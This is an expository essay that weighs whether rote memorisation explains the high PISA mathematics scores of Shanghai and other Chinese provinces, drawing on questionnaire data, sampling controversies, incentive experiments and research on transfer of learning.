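Students who chose memorisation more often did worse on 78 of the 84 questions. For each extra point of memorisation, their odds of answering correctly were about 10% lower on questions of medium difficulty and more than 20% lower on the hardest. Students who chose elaboration more often did worse on questions with a difficulty below about 480 points but better on those above 600. On the revolving-door question, the odds of success were 35% higher for each extra point of elaboration. Students who combined elaboration with control were about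 twice as successful on that question as those who mainly memorised.

This is evidence against the premise that rote learning causes high scores, but it is only a correlation. Echazarra and colleagues note that students' ability may determine how they study, rather than the reverse. A student who doesn't understand a mathematics lesson may memorise the formulas because nothing else seems possible. In Shanghai, students with more interest in mathematics and more confidence in their ability chose memorisation less often, as we would expect if weaker students resort to it.

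A hard question is also not necessarily an unfamiliar one. When Echazarra and colleagues took account of difficulty, it no longer mattered whether a question had an open answer or required students to formulate the problem themselves. Their analysis shows that memorisers struggle with hard questions, but not how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliarity.

Students in Shanghai who memorised also did better on the revolving-door question, relative to their classmates, than students who memorised in the average OECD country. Echazarra and colleagues found a similar contrast between Hong Kong and Germany, and suggest that children in Hong Kong have more early experience with memorisation. The contrast could also arise because students in the two places mean different things when they say they memorise.

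### Why the answers are hard to compare

The questionnaire records what students say about their studying, which may differ from what they do. It also covers only mathematics, although Chinese students do much of their reciting in language lessons. The translation can also affect the answers, because Chinese has a disparaging expression for rote learning, *siji yingbei*, and a neutral verb for learning something by heart, *bei*. A student who would readily admit to *bei* might deny *siji yingbei*.

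Culture can also affect how students answer a questionnaire: when they rate how strongly they agree with each statement, students in some countries agree more readily than those in others, whatever the statement. *Cross-Cultural Comparative Questionnaire Issues* (Kyllonen, Burrus and colleagues, 2010) discusses this response-style bias as a problem for PISA. Making students choose one of three statements largely avoids the bias, because they can't agree with all three.

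But a forced choice measures preferences, not how much students memorise. Suppose one student spends eight hours a week memorising mathematics and twelve connecting ideas, while another spends two hours memorising and three connecting. They may well give identical answers because they divide their time in the same proportions, even though the first does four times as much memorising. Shanghai's average index is therefore compatible with a lot of memorisation, provided its students also spend a lot of time on other ways of learning.

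The format also treats memorising and understanding as alternatives. A student who repeatedly works through an example to see why the method works has to tick one box, and their answer will look the same as that of a student who repeats the steps blindly. Research on Chinese learners suggests this is a serious omission.

### The paradox of the Chinese learner

Education researchers have long puzzled over why Chinese students score highly when they appear to learn by rote. David Watkins and John Biggs discussed this in *The Chinese Learner* (1996), a collection of studies that made the "paradox of the Chinese learner" a standard topic. Morrison (2006) describes the paradox in *Paradox Lost*: Chinese students do so well despite large classes, constant testing, authoritarian teaching and a lot of memorisation, conditions that Western educators generally consider bad for learning.

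In the same collection, Ference Marton, Gloria Dall'Alba and Tse Lai Kun argued that Western observers had confused two kinds of repetition. Some people repeat a text mechanically until they can reproduce it, while others look for something different in it each time. One person they interviewed said, "each time I repeat, I would have some new idea of understanding" (quoted in Chan and Mousley, 2005, *Using Word Problems in Malaysian Mathematics Education*).

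This might happen with the argument for the area of a circle that cuts the circle into wedges and rearranges them into a near-rectangle. On a second reading, a pupil might notice that half of the curved edges lie along the top and half along the bottom, which is why the near-rectangle's width is half the circumference. On a third, the pupil might realise that thinner wedges make the shape more nearly rectangular. By then the pupil has probably also memorised the argument while coming to understand it.

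The idea has a long history. Zhu Xi, a twelfth-century Confucian philosopher, taught that people must think about what they recite to grasp its meaning, and recite it to make their understanding secure. Biggs and Watkins offered a more practical explanation, that learners use repetition more when the tasks they grow up with seem to require it. Learning to write thousands of Chinese characters is one such task.

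Later studies refined the distinction. Bo Dahlin and David Watkins interviewed 48 secondary school students in Hong Kong and 18 German students at an international school there. Almost all of the Chinese students remembered having to recite texts at school, compared with half of the Germans. Dahlin and Watkins concluded that repetition can both fix material in the mind and deepen understanding. *Memorisation is not rote learning* (Xu, 2022), which followed Chinese students at an Australian university for 18 months, likewise found that repetition can generate new meanings.

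David Kember places approaches to learning on a continuum. At one end, students memorise without intending to understand, and at the other they seek understanding without trying to memorise. In between, some understand the material before memorising it, while others memorise it first and then work out what it means. In *Why do Chinese students out-perform those from the West?* (2016), he argues that East Asian students use these intermediate approaches more often, and that the resulting store of knowledge may help them in international tests. If he is right, memorisation contributes to the scores in combination with understanding, so the scores are little evidence of what memorisation could achieve alone.

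#### A case from Malaysia

The interview studies rely on learners' accounts of themselves, whereas Chan and Mousley also report what happened in a classroom. Over two and a half years, Chan taught 290 students at a private college in Malaysia, most of them from Chinese-language schools. She replaced many of their usual technical exercises with word problems, including one on compound interest:

A = A₀(1 + r/k)^(kt)

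Here A₀ is the deposit, A is the amount after t years, r is the yearly interest rate and k is the number of times a year that the bank pays interest. The students had to find the deposit that would grow to 100,000 ringgit in ten years at 8%, with interest paid quarterly. (It is about 45,289 ringgit.)

Most students began by trying to find A, because they expected the final amount to be the unknown. When Chan asked for the value of k if the bank pays interest every half-year, one student answered "half". After she explained the correct values, the students were most interested in copying out a list to memorise: 1 for annual payments, 2 for half-yearly, 4 for quarterly and 12 for monthly. This is rote learning in the strict sense, because a student who knew the list without understanding it could not work out that k is 6 when the bank pays interest every two months.

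Over time, however, the students learned the principle behind the list. Those who practised most diligently eventually did well on a range of questions, and Chan and Mousley came to think that most students needed plenty of examples before they had the confidence to work independently. Even then, one student was content to remember a few model solutions and match each problem to one of them. Another preferred to approach each problem afresh, and asked what would happen if a new kind of problem fitted none of the models.

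The project had no comparison group, so it cannot show that practice caused the improvement. But it suggests that students from similar schools with the same teacher can use practice in quite different ways.

#### Objections

Morrison objects that researchers have based broad claims about "the Chinese learner" on small, unrepresentative samples. The study by Marton and his colleagues involved 18 teacher educators. Much of the other research comes from Hong Kong or Taiwan, or from Chinese students abroad, where schools and examinations differ from the mainland's. There are exceptions, such as a study of 1,331 students in Beijing, but those students all attended a single school.

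He also doubts that it makes sense to look for one way of learning among so many people. A finding about teenagers in Hong Kong may not hold for rural Gansu, or even for Shanghai. The same objection applies equally to the stereotype that "the Chinese" learn by rote.

Some of the evidence Morrison cites does support the stereotype. In a study of Macao, he and Joan Tang found that rote learning without deep understanding was common. Students took up to two tests a day, and one respondent said that after a test "they forget all". Macao still scored higher than predicted on both of the problem-solving tests described earlier. Either the schools had changed by then, or this kind of cramming can coexist with learning that transfers better.

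### Teaching with variation

The research on repetition leaves open what students repeat, which matters because thirty copies of one exercise don't teach the same thing as thirty carefully varied exercises, even though the amount of practice is the same.

*Teaching with procedural variation* links Chinese ideas about repetition to a theory of variation, which Gu Lingyuan, Huang Rongjin and Ference Marton applied to mathematics teaching in 2004. According to the theory, learners notice a feature of a problem when that feature changes while the rest stays the same. A teacher can use this to make a concept clearer, for instance by showing triangles in many positions so that pupils stop assuming that the base is always at the bottom. A teacher can also arrange problems in a sequence that leads from a familiar one to a harder one. Here is a short sequence of this kind:

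1. A farmer uses 24 metres of fence to make a rectangular pen 8 metres long. What is its area? (The pen is 4 metres wide, so its area is 32 square metres.)
2. The farmer uses the same fence but changes the length to 7 metres, then 6, then 5. What is the area each time? (35, 36 and 35 square metres.)
3. The length is 8 metres again, but an existing wall replaces one of the 8-metre sides. What is the area now? (That leaves 16 metres of fence for the two remaining sides, so the pen is 8 metres wide and its area is 64 square metres.)
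4. The wall and the fence stay the same, but now the pupil knows that the area is 64 square metres and has to find the length. (It can be 8 or 16 metres.)

In the second problem, only the length changes, and pupils can see that the same fence encloses different areas and that the area is largest when the pen is square. The third problem restores the original length and adds a wall. Pupils who compare it with the first discover that their earlier method depended on the fence going all the way round. In the fourth, the known and unknown quantities swap, and there are two answers.

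A page of exercises could instead all resemble the first problem: 24 metres of fence and a length of 8, then 30 metres and a length of 9, then 50 metres and a length of 16. Pupils can do all of these without knowing why the method works, by halving the fence, subtracting the length and multiplying the result by the length. If they then apply the rule to the pen beside the wall, they get 12 − 8 = 4 and 4 × 8 = 32, which is half the correct area.

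An observer might describe both lessons as drill, which is one reason why reports of endless practice in Chinese schools are weak evidence of rote learning. But teaching with variation also makes it less certain that PISA's problems are new to the students. Students who have solved the pen problem with and without a wall, forwards and backwards, will find a question about a garden beside a house fairly familiar.

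### Drilling for the *gaokao*

Students do plenty of less thoughtful drilling before the *gaokao*, the exam that largely determines which university they can attend. A record 13.42 million people registered for it in 2024. Senior secondary schools commonly finish the syllabus early and devote the final year to revision and mock exams. Students call working through masses of questions *shuati*. Hengshui High School in Hebei and Maotanchang High School in Anhui became famous for their results and for timetables that run from early morning until late evening.

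These schools are poor guides to the PISA results. Neither is in B-S-J-Z, and students who take PISA at 15 are usually two or three years away from the *gaokao*. They have some experience of cramming, though, because another exam, the *zhongkao*, determines at about that age who may attend an academic senior secondary school.

Chinese authorities have tried to reduce drilling. *Lessons that matter* describes three decades of reform in Shanghai, Hong Kong, Singapore and Korea, and argues that the reformers wanted a different kind of education, not higher test scores. In October 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan for educational evaluation. It called for more open questions and less predictable formats to discourage rote memorisation and mechanical *shuati*.

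In 2024, examiners cut the national mathematics papers for provinces with the newer form of the *gaokao* from 22 questions to 19. They kept the time at two hours so that candidates had longer to think about each question. Jiangsu and Zhejiang use one of these papers, while Beijing and Shanghai set their own.

The last question on the paper for Jiangsu and Zhejiang introduced a definition that candidates had to learn on the spot. In an arithmetic sequence, the difference between neighbouring terms is always the same. Such a sequence is "separable" at two positions if one can remove the terms there and sort the rest into groups of four, each of which forms an arithmetic sequence.

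The first part asks which pairs of positions work for a sequence of six terms. If the sequence is the numbers 1 to 6, for example, the only pairs that work are 1 and 2, 1 and 6, and 5 and 6, because removing each pair leaves four consecutive numbers. Later parts require proofs about longer sequences, including a proof that a randomly chosen pair of positions works with a probability of more than one in eight. Candidates needed to know what an arithmetic sequence is but could not answer by recalling a standard procedure.

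Little is known about how much such questions have changed students' habits, because examination marks do not show how students prepared. Teachers and publishers have responded by compiling practice sets of "new definition" problems, so the new format has also become material for *shuati*. The questions may still serve their purpose, since a student who works through fifty unfamiliar definitions may become better at making sense of the next one. But the student may only learn to recognise the few types that examiners tend to use.

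## What else could explain the scores?

Even if students in B-S-J-Z learned mainly by rote, something else could be raising their scores. The four places are rich, some of the weakest students probably never sat the test, and those who did may have tried harder than students elsewhere. Home life matters too, since children who grew up in Australia with East Asian parents scored almost as high as students in Shanghai. Two experiments in England, which used teaching methods from Singapore, come closest to testing the teaching directly, and the gains were small.

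### Four wealthy places

About 12,000 students represented mainland China in 2018. Caixin Global's *China tops global education test amid persistent criticism of cherry picking* (2019) pointed out that they all came from two wealthy megacities and two developed eastern provinces, and that none came from poorer inland areas, where schools are generally worse. The 2025 sample was of similar size, according to 欧. The PIE News' *China's PISA not representative, say experts* reports that the OECD says the results are not meant to represent the whole country, although people often read them that way.

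China's ranking can change a great deal depending on which places take part. Li reported in *China falls from top in global education ranking* that the mainland fell from first in every subject to 6th in mathematics, 10th in science and 27th in reading when Beijing, Jiangsu and Guangdong joined Shanghai in 2015. In 2018, Zhejiang replaced Guangdong, and the mainland came first in all three subjects again.

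A rough calculation gives an idea of how much Guangdong could have mattered. It had nearly half the population of the four places that took part in 2015. Suppose that it accounted for half the students, and that the other three places averaged 590 points in mathematics, about what B-S-J-Z scored in 2018. Guangdong's own average, x, then follows from the combined score of 531:

0.5 × 590 + 0.5 × x = 531

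This gives x = 472, which is 18 points below that year's OECD average. The true figure could be quite different, because the other three places may not have averaged 590. The mainland also switched from paper to computers in 2015, and Shanghai's students had done much worse on computers than on paper in 2012. But the 2018 test was also on computers, so the switch can't fully explain the lower scores in 2015.

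Guangdong's effect on the scores is hard to reconcile with the view that they come from rote learning. Its students prepare for the same kind of examinations as students in Zhejiang, and the stereotype of the drilled Chinese pupil covers them too. If drill were enough to produce a top score, adding Guangdong should have made little difference.

Results from other provinces might help, but they have not been published. Schleicher said in 2010 that PISA had been run in 12 Chinese provinces and that even some very poor areas came close to the OECD average. In 2013 he described these tests as the Chinese authorities' own experiments, with unrepresentative samples. Schulte notes that researchers who saw some of the data found a wide gap between town and country. A score near the OECD average would be impressive for a poor rural area, but it would not put China at the top of the PISA rankings.

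### The missing teenagers

A second problem is that the test leaves out some 15-year-olds within the chosen places. PISA samples only those enrolled in school at grade 7 or above. In 2012 the sample represented 79% of Shanghai's 15-year-olds, compared with around 90% in most OECD countries.

Critics suspected that the missing students were mainly the children of rural migrants. China's household registration system, the *hukou*, ties many public services to where a family is registered. Children inherit their parents' registration, so a girl born in Shanghai may officially belong to a village where she has never lived. Tom Loveless, an education researcher at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued in Education Next's *Attention OECD-PISA* that Shanghai had left migrants' children out of its count of 15-year-olds.

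*Response to the Brookings Institution Attack on PISA* (Tucker and Schleicher, 2013) refuted that claim. It reported that migrants made up more than 26% of Shanghai's 2012 sample, close to their 28% share of the city's residents, and that 44% of the sample came from middle schools, which all migrant children can attend. A reply from Shanghai in Education Week (2013) gave the migrants' average scores as 594 in mathematics, 555 in reading and 565 in science, higher than those of every other participating country or economy.

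Loveless (2014) then shifted the argument to migrant teenagers who had left the city before the test. Most of Shanghai's academic high schools were closed to them, and they had to take the *gaokao* in the province where they were registered. He calculated that 15-year-olds made up 1.2872% of the population in the average country or region in PISA. Shanghai had 23 million people, so he expected about 296,000 of them, but the city had reported only 108,056.

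The expected number is probably too high, because Shanghai has an exceptionally low birth rate and attracts many young workers without children. The method's predictions can also be very inaccurate for individual countries. Albania had 87% more 15-year-olds than the method predicts, and Latvia had a third fewer. Loveless defends the method by citing a correlation of 0.964 between the predicted and reported numbers, but almost any such method would produce a high correlation, because large countries have more teenagers than small ones.

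His census data are more convincing. In 2010, among children in the city without a Shanghai *hukou*, there were fewer than 40% as many 14-year-olds as one-year-olds. Tucker and Schleicher used the same census to argue that there had been no exodus, since 15-year-olds outnumbered children of every age from 6 to 14. Loveless replies that migrant numbers rise again at 15 because young people arrive to look for work. If he is right, many of these arrivals would not have been in school, so PISA would not have tested them. However, the census covers only one point in time, and some of the difference between one-year-olds and 14-year-olds may only mean that more young families had moved to the city recently.

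How much could the missing students matter? Suppose first that the 21% of Shanghai's 15-year-olds outside the sample would have scored 100 points lower in mathematics than those inside it. Shanghai's average would then have been

613 − 0.21 × 100 = 592

and the city would still have come first. If Loveless's estimate of 296,000 is correct, the sample represented only about 29% of the teenagers one would expect to find. To pull Shanghai down to the OECD average of 494, the other 71% would have had to average about 446, almost 150 points less than the migrants who did take the test. Many of them were also living in other provinces, where no survey of Shanghai's schools would look for them. Selection probably inflated Shanghai's lead, but it is unlikely to have created all of it. Schucher (2015), in *Verfälschte PISA-Ergebnisse?* ("Falsified PISA results?"), an independent review of the question,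 likewise found no support for allegations of cheating, though it left doubts about what the scores reflect.

The mainland's worst round was 2015, which should have been its best if low coverage were the main cause of high scores. The sample that year represented about 64% of 15-year-olds in the four places that took part, compared with about 81% in B-S-J-Z in 2018. The OECD's *Important note regarding countries participating in PISA 2025* lists six participants that missed one or more of the sampling standards, including the United States and Canada but not B-S-J-Z.

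A sample can meet the standards and still leave out many teenagers. The standards normally allow a participant to exclude up to 5% of enrolled students. The OECD's *The PISA target population, the PISA samples and the definition of schools*, an annex to the 2018 results, estimates that excluding this many would probably raise a country's average by less than 5 points. Teenagers who are not in school don't count towards the limit, and the OECD's *The PISA target population and the PISA samples* confirms that they were again ineligible for the test in 2025.

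### Effort on the day

Some students may not try very hard on PISA because it doesn't count towards their grades. If students in Shanghai do their best and students elsewhere don't, part of the gap in their scores is due to effort rather than knowledge.

Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, tested this in two American and four Shanghai high schools. Tenth-grade students had 25 minutes to answer 25 mathematics questions from past PISA tests. Just before the test, a randomly chosen group of the American students received an envelope with 25 one-dollar bills and learned that they would lose a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. In Shanghai the envelope held 90 yuan, which the researchers judged roughly equivalent based on Big Mac prices. Because the offer came as a surprise, it could affect how hard students tried but not how they had prepared.

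The money made a clear difference in the United States and almost none in Shanghai. The fullest results, in a working paper by Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017), cover 447 American students and the first 280 in Shanghai:

| | United States | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Extra correct answers with payment | 1.36 to 1.59 | 0.22 to 0.25 |
| In standard deviations | 0.20 to 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Statistically significant? | Yes | No |

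The unpaid American students began to leave questions blank in the second half of the test. Paying students raised the share of these later questions they attempted by about 10 percentage points. Paid students also got more of the attempted questions right, so they were not merely guessing more.

These effects are small compared with the gap between the two groups. Without payment, the American students averaged 10.22 correct answers and the Shanghai students 20.50, according to the trial's entry in a public registry (Gneezy, 2018), which includes a second round of testing in Shanghai. Payment therefore closed 13% to 15% of the gap of about 10.3 questions. Gneezy and colleagues also estimated that similar effort on the real test would have raised the American mathematics score in 2012 by 22 to 24 points. That would have moved the United States from 36th place to 19th, but closed only 17%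 to 18% of its 132-point gap with Shanghai.

The true share could be larger, because 25 dollars may not be enough to get a teenager's full effort. It could also be smaller, because none of the schools were representative of their countries and the real PISA test is longer and more varied. Students in Shanghai had less room to improve, because they already answered four questions in five correctly. Gneezy and colleagues doubt that this explains the lack of an effect, since the best of the Shanghai schools showed the largest gain. Boys in Shanghai answered about one more question correctly when they were paid, but this estimate is unreliable because the analysis included only three schools.

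There are other limits to what effort can explain. The American students with the lowest predicted scores attempted more questions when paid but got hardly any more right, presumably because they didn't know how to answer them. Trying harder also ought to help on any test, so it can't explain why Shanghai's lead was so much smaller in problem solving than in mathematics.

### Families and hours of study

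In its annex to the 2018 results, the OECD attributes the scores to everything students have learned since early childhood, at school, at home or elsewhere. A high national average therefore does not necessarily mean that a country's schools are good.

Children of East Asian parents who go to school elsewhere can help separate the effects of families from those of schools. In *Why do East Asian children perform so well in PISA?*, John Jerrim, who studies educational statistics, used Australia's 2012 results to look at students who were born there to East Asian parents and had gone to Australian schools. They averaged 605 points in mathematics, he wrote in The Conversation's *How East Asian children get so far ahead of their classmates*. That is higher than the averages of Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan, and 8 points below Shanghai's. Their classmates from families of Australian heritage scored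 more than 100 points lower.

These students reached Shanghai's level without going to school there. Jerrim found no single cause. SecEd's *The reasons behind East Asia's educational success* lists the parents' education, the choice of school, study after school and higher aspirations among the factors. The students with East Asian parents studied for about 15 hours a week outside school, compared with about nine for those of Australian heritage.

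Families who emigrate are not typical of the countries they leave, and Australia has long favoured skilled migrants, so part of the advantage may come from who moves there. The study undermines the assumption that the explanation has to lie in Chinese classrooms, but it does not rule out memorisation, since parents and tutors can drill children as well as any school can.

In PISA's 2012 questionnaire, students in Shanghai reported 13.8 hours a week of homework set by their teachers, compared with an OECD average of 4.9. Over a 40-week school year, the difference comes to more than 350 hours. With that much extra practice, they could score higher than students elsewhere even if they learned no more per hour.

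The Conversation's *Claims of East Asia's 'chalk and talk' teaching success are wrong* attributes the whole region's scores mainly to long hours of study outside school, and notes that East Asian students attend coaching classes more often than Australian students do. But homework hours vary widely within the region. Singapore's students reported 9.4 hours a week, while Japan's reported 3.8 and Korea's 2.9, both below the OECD average. Private lessons may make up the difference in Korea, where they are very common.

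In 2021 China banned companies from teaching school subjects for profit to pupils in the nine years of compulsory education, which allows a rough test of how much tutoring matters. B-S-J-Z's mathematics score was 21 points higher in 2025 than in 2018, and its science score was 7 points higher, while its reading score fell. Commercial tutoring is therefore very unlikely to have been essential to the mathematics results. But some of it continued in secret, and parents could replace it with help at home, so we can't use the comparison to measure what private study contributes.

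In 2025, according to the OECD, students' social and economic background accounted for less than 10% of the variation in science scores within B-S-J-Z, compared with an average of 12% in OECD countries. Families could still help explain the scores. If nearly all parents, rich and poor, expect long hours of study, their expectations could raise everyone's score while adding little to the differences between students.

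### Why country averages can mislead

The same problem affects memorisation. Suppose that students in one country memorise more than those in another and score higher. It is tempting to conclude that memorising raises scores, but the relationship among individual students may run the other way. Take three invented students in each of two countries:

| | Hours of memorising a week | Score |
|---|---|---|
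| **Country A** | 1 | 520 |
| | 2 | 500 |
| | 3 | 480 |
| **Country B** | 4 | 620 |
| | 5 | 600 |
| | 6 | 580 |

The averages are two hours and 500 points in country A, and five hours and 600 points in country B. Anyone who saw only these would think that three more hours of memorising were worth 100 points. Yet in both countries, each extra hour goes with a score 20 points *lower*. The scores follow two simple formulas, where h is the number of hours:

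Country A: score = 540 − 20h

Country B: score = 700 − 20h

Country B has some other advantage, such as better teachers, that adds 160 points to every student's score. If each hour of memorising lowers a student's score by 20 points, a student in country A who copied country B's habits by going from two hours to five would drop from 500 to 440.

Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy, which means inferring something about individuals from the averages of their groups. The real data have something of the same pattern, since students who memorised more in Echazarra and colleagues' analysis did worse on hard questions than others in the same country. But this may be because weaker students memorise more, and only random assignment would rule that out.

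### Trying East Asian teaching in England

We can't tell from high scores in China how Chinese methods affect pupils in England. England has borrowed more than most countries from East Asia. From 2014 the government paid for English and Shanghai teachers to visit each other's schools, and it later funded the spread of "mastery" teaching, in which a class covers fewer topics in more depth and moves through them together. When B-S-J-Z came top in 2018, The Star's *Scores bolster case for Shanghai math in British schools* (2019) took the result as support for the policy.

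In 2015, Jerrim and the economist Anna Vignoles reported two randomised trials of Mathematics Mastery, a programme based on teaching in Singapore. One trial involved children aged five and six, and the other involved children aged 11 and 12. Together, the analysis covered 127 schools and more than 10,000 pupils. Some schools, chosen at random, adopted the programme at once, and the others carried on as before. After a year, pupils in the programme were ahead by about 0.10 standard deviations in the younger group and 0.06 in the older one. Neither difference was statistically significant by itself, but the combined effect of about 0.07 was.

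PISA's scale has a standard deviation of roughly 100 points, so an effect of this size would be about 7 points. Shanghai led the OECD average by 119 points in mathematics in 2012. The comparison is crude because the trials used different tests and lasted only a year, when teachers were still new to the method. Gains might build up or fade over ten years of schooling.

The evidence on the Shanghai exchange is weaker because schools were not assigned to it at random. Researchers at Sheffield Hallam University compared participating primary schools with similar schools that had not taken part. They found no clear improvement in mathematics results at age 11, though results at age seven were somewhat more encouraging.

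Mathematics Mastery uses objects and diagrams to give symbols a meaning, and the teachers who went to Shanghai brought back carefully varied exercises like the sequence of fencing problems. Neither project tried to make pupils learn by rote, so even a large gain would have been evidence for teaching that aims at understanding, not for the premise that rote learning causes the high scores.

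## When does memorised knowledge help people solve new problems?

In experiments, people readily use what they have memorised on problems that closely resemble the ones they learned from. When a problem looks different, they often fail to use it, even if they remember everything they need. In these experiments, unlike in PISA, researchers know what people learned before they met the new problem.

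### Shared elements or general principles

In the nineteenth century, many educators defended teaching Latin and geometry by arguing that they trained the mind for everything else. Two American psychologists, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth, tested this idea in 1901. In one experiment, people practised estimating the areas of paper rectangles until they became much more accurate. They also got better at estimating larger areas and other shapes, but improved much less. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only as far as the two share "identical elements", such as a fact or a procedure.

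On this view, memorising πr² helps people find the area of any circle but not solve a problem about the openings of a revolving door. The theory is hard to refute, though, because "element" is so vague that a supporter can usually find a shared one after transfer has occurred.

Charles Judd offered a rival account in 1908, based on an experiment in which boys threw darts at an underwater target. Light bends as it leaves water, so the target isn't where it appears to be. Judd explained this to only one of two groups. With the target 12 inches down, the groups did equally well, since both needed practice. When he raised it to 4 inches, the boys who knew the principle adjusted quickly, while the others kept making errors based on their earlier practice. Judd published hardly any figures, but a 1941 repeat with air guns also found a modest advantage for boys who knew the principle.

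Thorndike and Woodworth's account predicts that drill prepares students only for problems that share elements with the ones they practised. On Judd's account, students can also solve problems without those shared elements, provided they understand why the method works.

### The radiation problem

Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) separated knowing a solution from noticing that it applies, two things that a test score mixes together. The paper used an old puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

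Some participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Roads lead to it from all directions, but they are mined so that a small group can cross safely while a whole army would set off the mines. The general divides his army and sends a small group down each road, and the groups arrive together. The same plan solves the medical problem, with rays in place of soldiers, so anyone who remembers the story has the solution.

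Gick and Holyoak later summarised their results in round figures:

| | Found the solution |
|---|---|
| No story | About 10% |
| Story, no hint | About 30% |
| Story, with a hint to use it | About 75% |

The story therefore added about 20 percentage points without a hint and 65 with one. The hint was only that something people had read might help, with no mention of rays or tumours.

In one version, students memorised the general's story along with two irrelevant ones, believing they were taking a memory test. Only 20% then solved the medical problem without a hint, compared with 92% of those who received the hint. The groups had at most 15 students, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Forgetting doesn't explain it either, because most of the students who failed remembered the solution but did not connect it with the medical problem.

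A mathematics test gives students part of the hint, because those who meet a question about a revolving door in a PISA mathematics paper know that some piece of school mathematics will help, although they still have to work out which. The 2012 problem-solving test gave them no such hint when it asked about an unfamiliar vending machine. That could be one reason why Shanghai's lead was so much smaller on that test, though nobody has tested this explanation.

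### How far is far?

Whether the radiation problem counts as near or far transfer depends on what one looks at. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci dealt with this difficulty in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002), which replaces the single distance between two tasks with several. Six of their dimensions describe the context, and they illustrated each with examples like these:

| Dimension | Near | Far |
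|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mice, then rats | Science, then art |
| Place | The same room | School, then the beach |
| Time | The same session | Years later |
| Purpose | Schoolwork both times | Schoolwork, then play |
| Company | Alone both times | Alone, then in a large group |
| Form | Written both times | A lecture, then wood carving |

By this scheme, the radiation problem is far from the general's story in subject, since one is medical and the other military, but near in most other ways, because participants usually tackled it in the same room a few minutes later. If they had encountered it at work a year later, presumably even fewer would have thought of the general.

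Barnett and Ceci also asked what people must transfer, such as a fixed procedure or a general principle, and how much they must do unaided. They divided the task into recognising that earlier learning is relevant, recalling it and applying it. Gick and Holyoak's hint spared participants the first step. Repetition mainly strengthens recall, so it doesn't help people recognise what is relevant, which is where most of Gick and Holyoak's participants failed.

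The dimensions have no common unit, so nobody can say whether a change of subject outweighs a delay of two years. They do explain how one researcher can report far transfer while another, measuring something different, denies it.

### Practice by recall

More than a century of experiments supports the finding that students who quiz themselves remember more than students who reread. Whether quizzing also helps them with questions they have not practised is less obvious. *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning* (Pan and Rickard, 2018) combined 192 results from 122 experiments with a total of 10,382 participants, most of them at university. In each experiment, some people practised recalling the material while others went over it in another way, usually by rereading. Everyone then took a final test that differed from the practice.

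Pan and Rickard expressed the benefit as *d*, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The overall figure was 0.40. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average person who had practised recall did better than about 66% of the others. The benefit depended heavily on what had changed between practice and test:

| What changed | *d* |
|---|---|
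| The cue, such as recalling "child" from "father" after practising with "mother" | 0.61 |
| The format, such as from short answers to multiple choice | 0.58 |
| The question now required application or inference | 0.32 |
| The problem to be solved | 0.29* |
| Which part of a fact or word pair to recall | 0.22* |
| The test covered material studied but not practised | 0.16* |

\* Not statistically significant.

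Even for problem solving, much of the benefit came from medical students who practised diagnosing cases and later diagnosed cases that were essentially the same. The benefit was close to zero for problems that people had learned to solve from worked examples.

Two conditions made transfer more likely. One was that the new question had the same answer as the old one. For instance, a student might learn that "reliability" is the word for the consistency of a measurement, and later have to say what is missing when a scale gives three different weights for one stone. The other was that practice involved more than a bare answer, such as an explanation or a chance to reread the whole text. Pan and Rickard's estimate for practice with both was

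0.21 + 0.35 + 0.22 = 0.78

where 0.21 is the benefit with neither condition, 0.35 is the addition for the same answer and 0.22 is the addition for richer practice. Studies with disappointing results are less likely to appear in journals, and when Pan and Rickard corrected for this, the 0.21 fell to almost nothing while the two additions hardly changed. People also transferred more if they had answered more questions correctly during practice, so it matters that they learn the material well in the first place.

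The benefit of plain recall practice can be limited to the exact answer practised. In *Does test-enhanced learning transfer for triple associates?* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2016), people learned words in sets of three and practised supplying a missing word from the other two. This greatly improved their memory for that word, but when a different word from the same set was missing, they did little or no better than people who had only restudied the set.

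These results count against the idea that drilling answers prepares students for different questions. But the comparison is with rereading, so a benefit of zero means that drilling and rereading were equally useful. Both groups may have used what they remembered.

### Fact quizzes and harder questions

Teachers often assume that students must master the facts before they can do anything more demanding with them. Agarwal (2019), in *Retrieval practice & Bloom’s taxonomy*, tested whether extra practice on facts improves answers to harder questions. (Bloom's taxonomy is a widely used ranking of educational goals, with remembering at the bottom.)

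In the first experiment, 48 college students read eight passages, each setting out both sides of a controversy, such as whether welfare does more harm than good. They took a multiple-choice quiz on some of the passages and reread others. A fact question might ask for an author's main reason for opposing welfare, which the passage stated. A higher-order question might present a new statement and ask which of the two authors would agree with it. Students saw the correct answer after each question, and two days later they answered reworded versions of the questions.

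A second experiment, with 48 other students, gave most passages two quizzes. The table shows the final scores, with the second experiment in the last three rows:

| Practice after first reading | Fact questions | Higher-order questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 44% |
| Second reading | 54% | 49% |
| Fact quiz | 78% | 46% |
| Higher-order quiz | 53% | 72% |
| Two fact quizzes | 90% | 48% |
| Two higher-order quizzes | 53% | 85% |
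| One quiz of each kind | 78% | 71% |

Students who took two fact quizzes remembered nearly all the facts, but they did no better on higher-order questions than students in the first experiment who had read the passage twice. Higher-order quizzes, in turn, did not improve students' memory of the facts. In a third experiment, which used sixth-graders' history textbook, students answered 56% of the higher-order questions correctly without quizzes, 75% after higher-order quizzes and 82% after quizzes that mixed both kinds of question.

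Every student had read the passages, so the experiments compared better and worse memory for the facts. They don't show that students can do without facts. Memory may also explain some of the gains on higher-order questions. Nebel points out in *Retrieval Practice and Bloom's Taxonomy* that the practice and final questions were extremely similar, which makes this fairly near transfer. A student who had seen the right answer two days earlier could remember it. The harder quizzes may have taught students how to analyse an argument, or only the correct analysis of this particular one.

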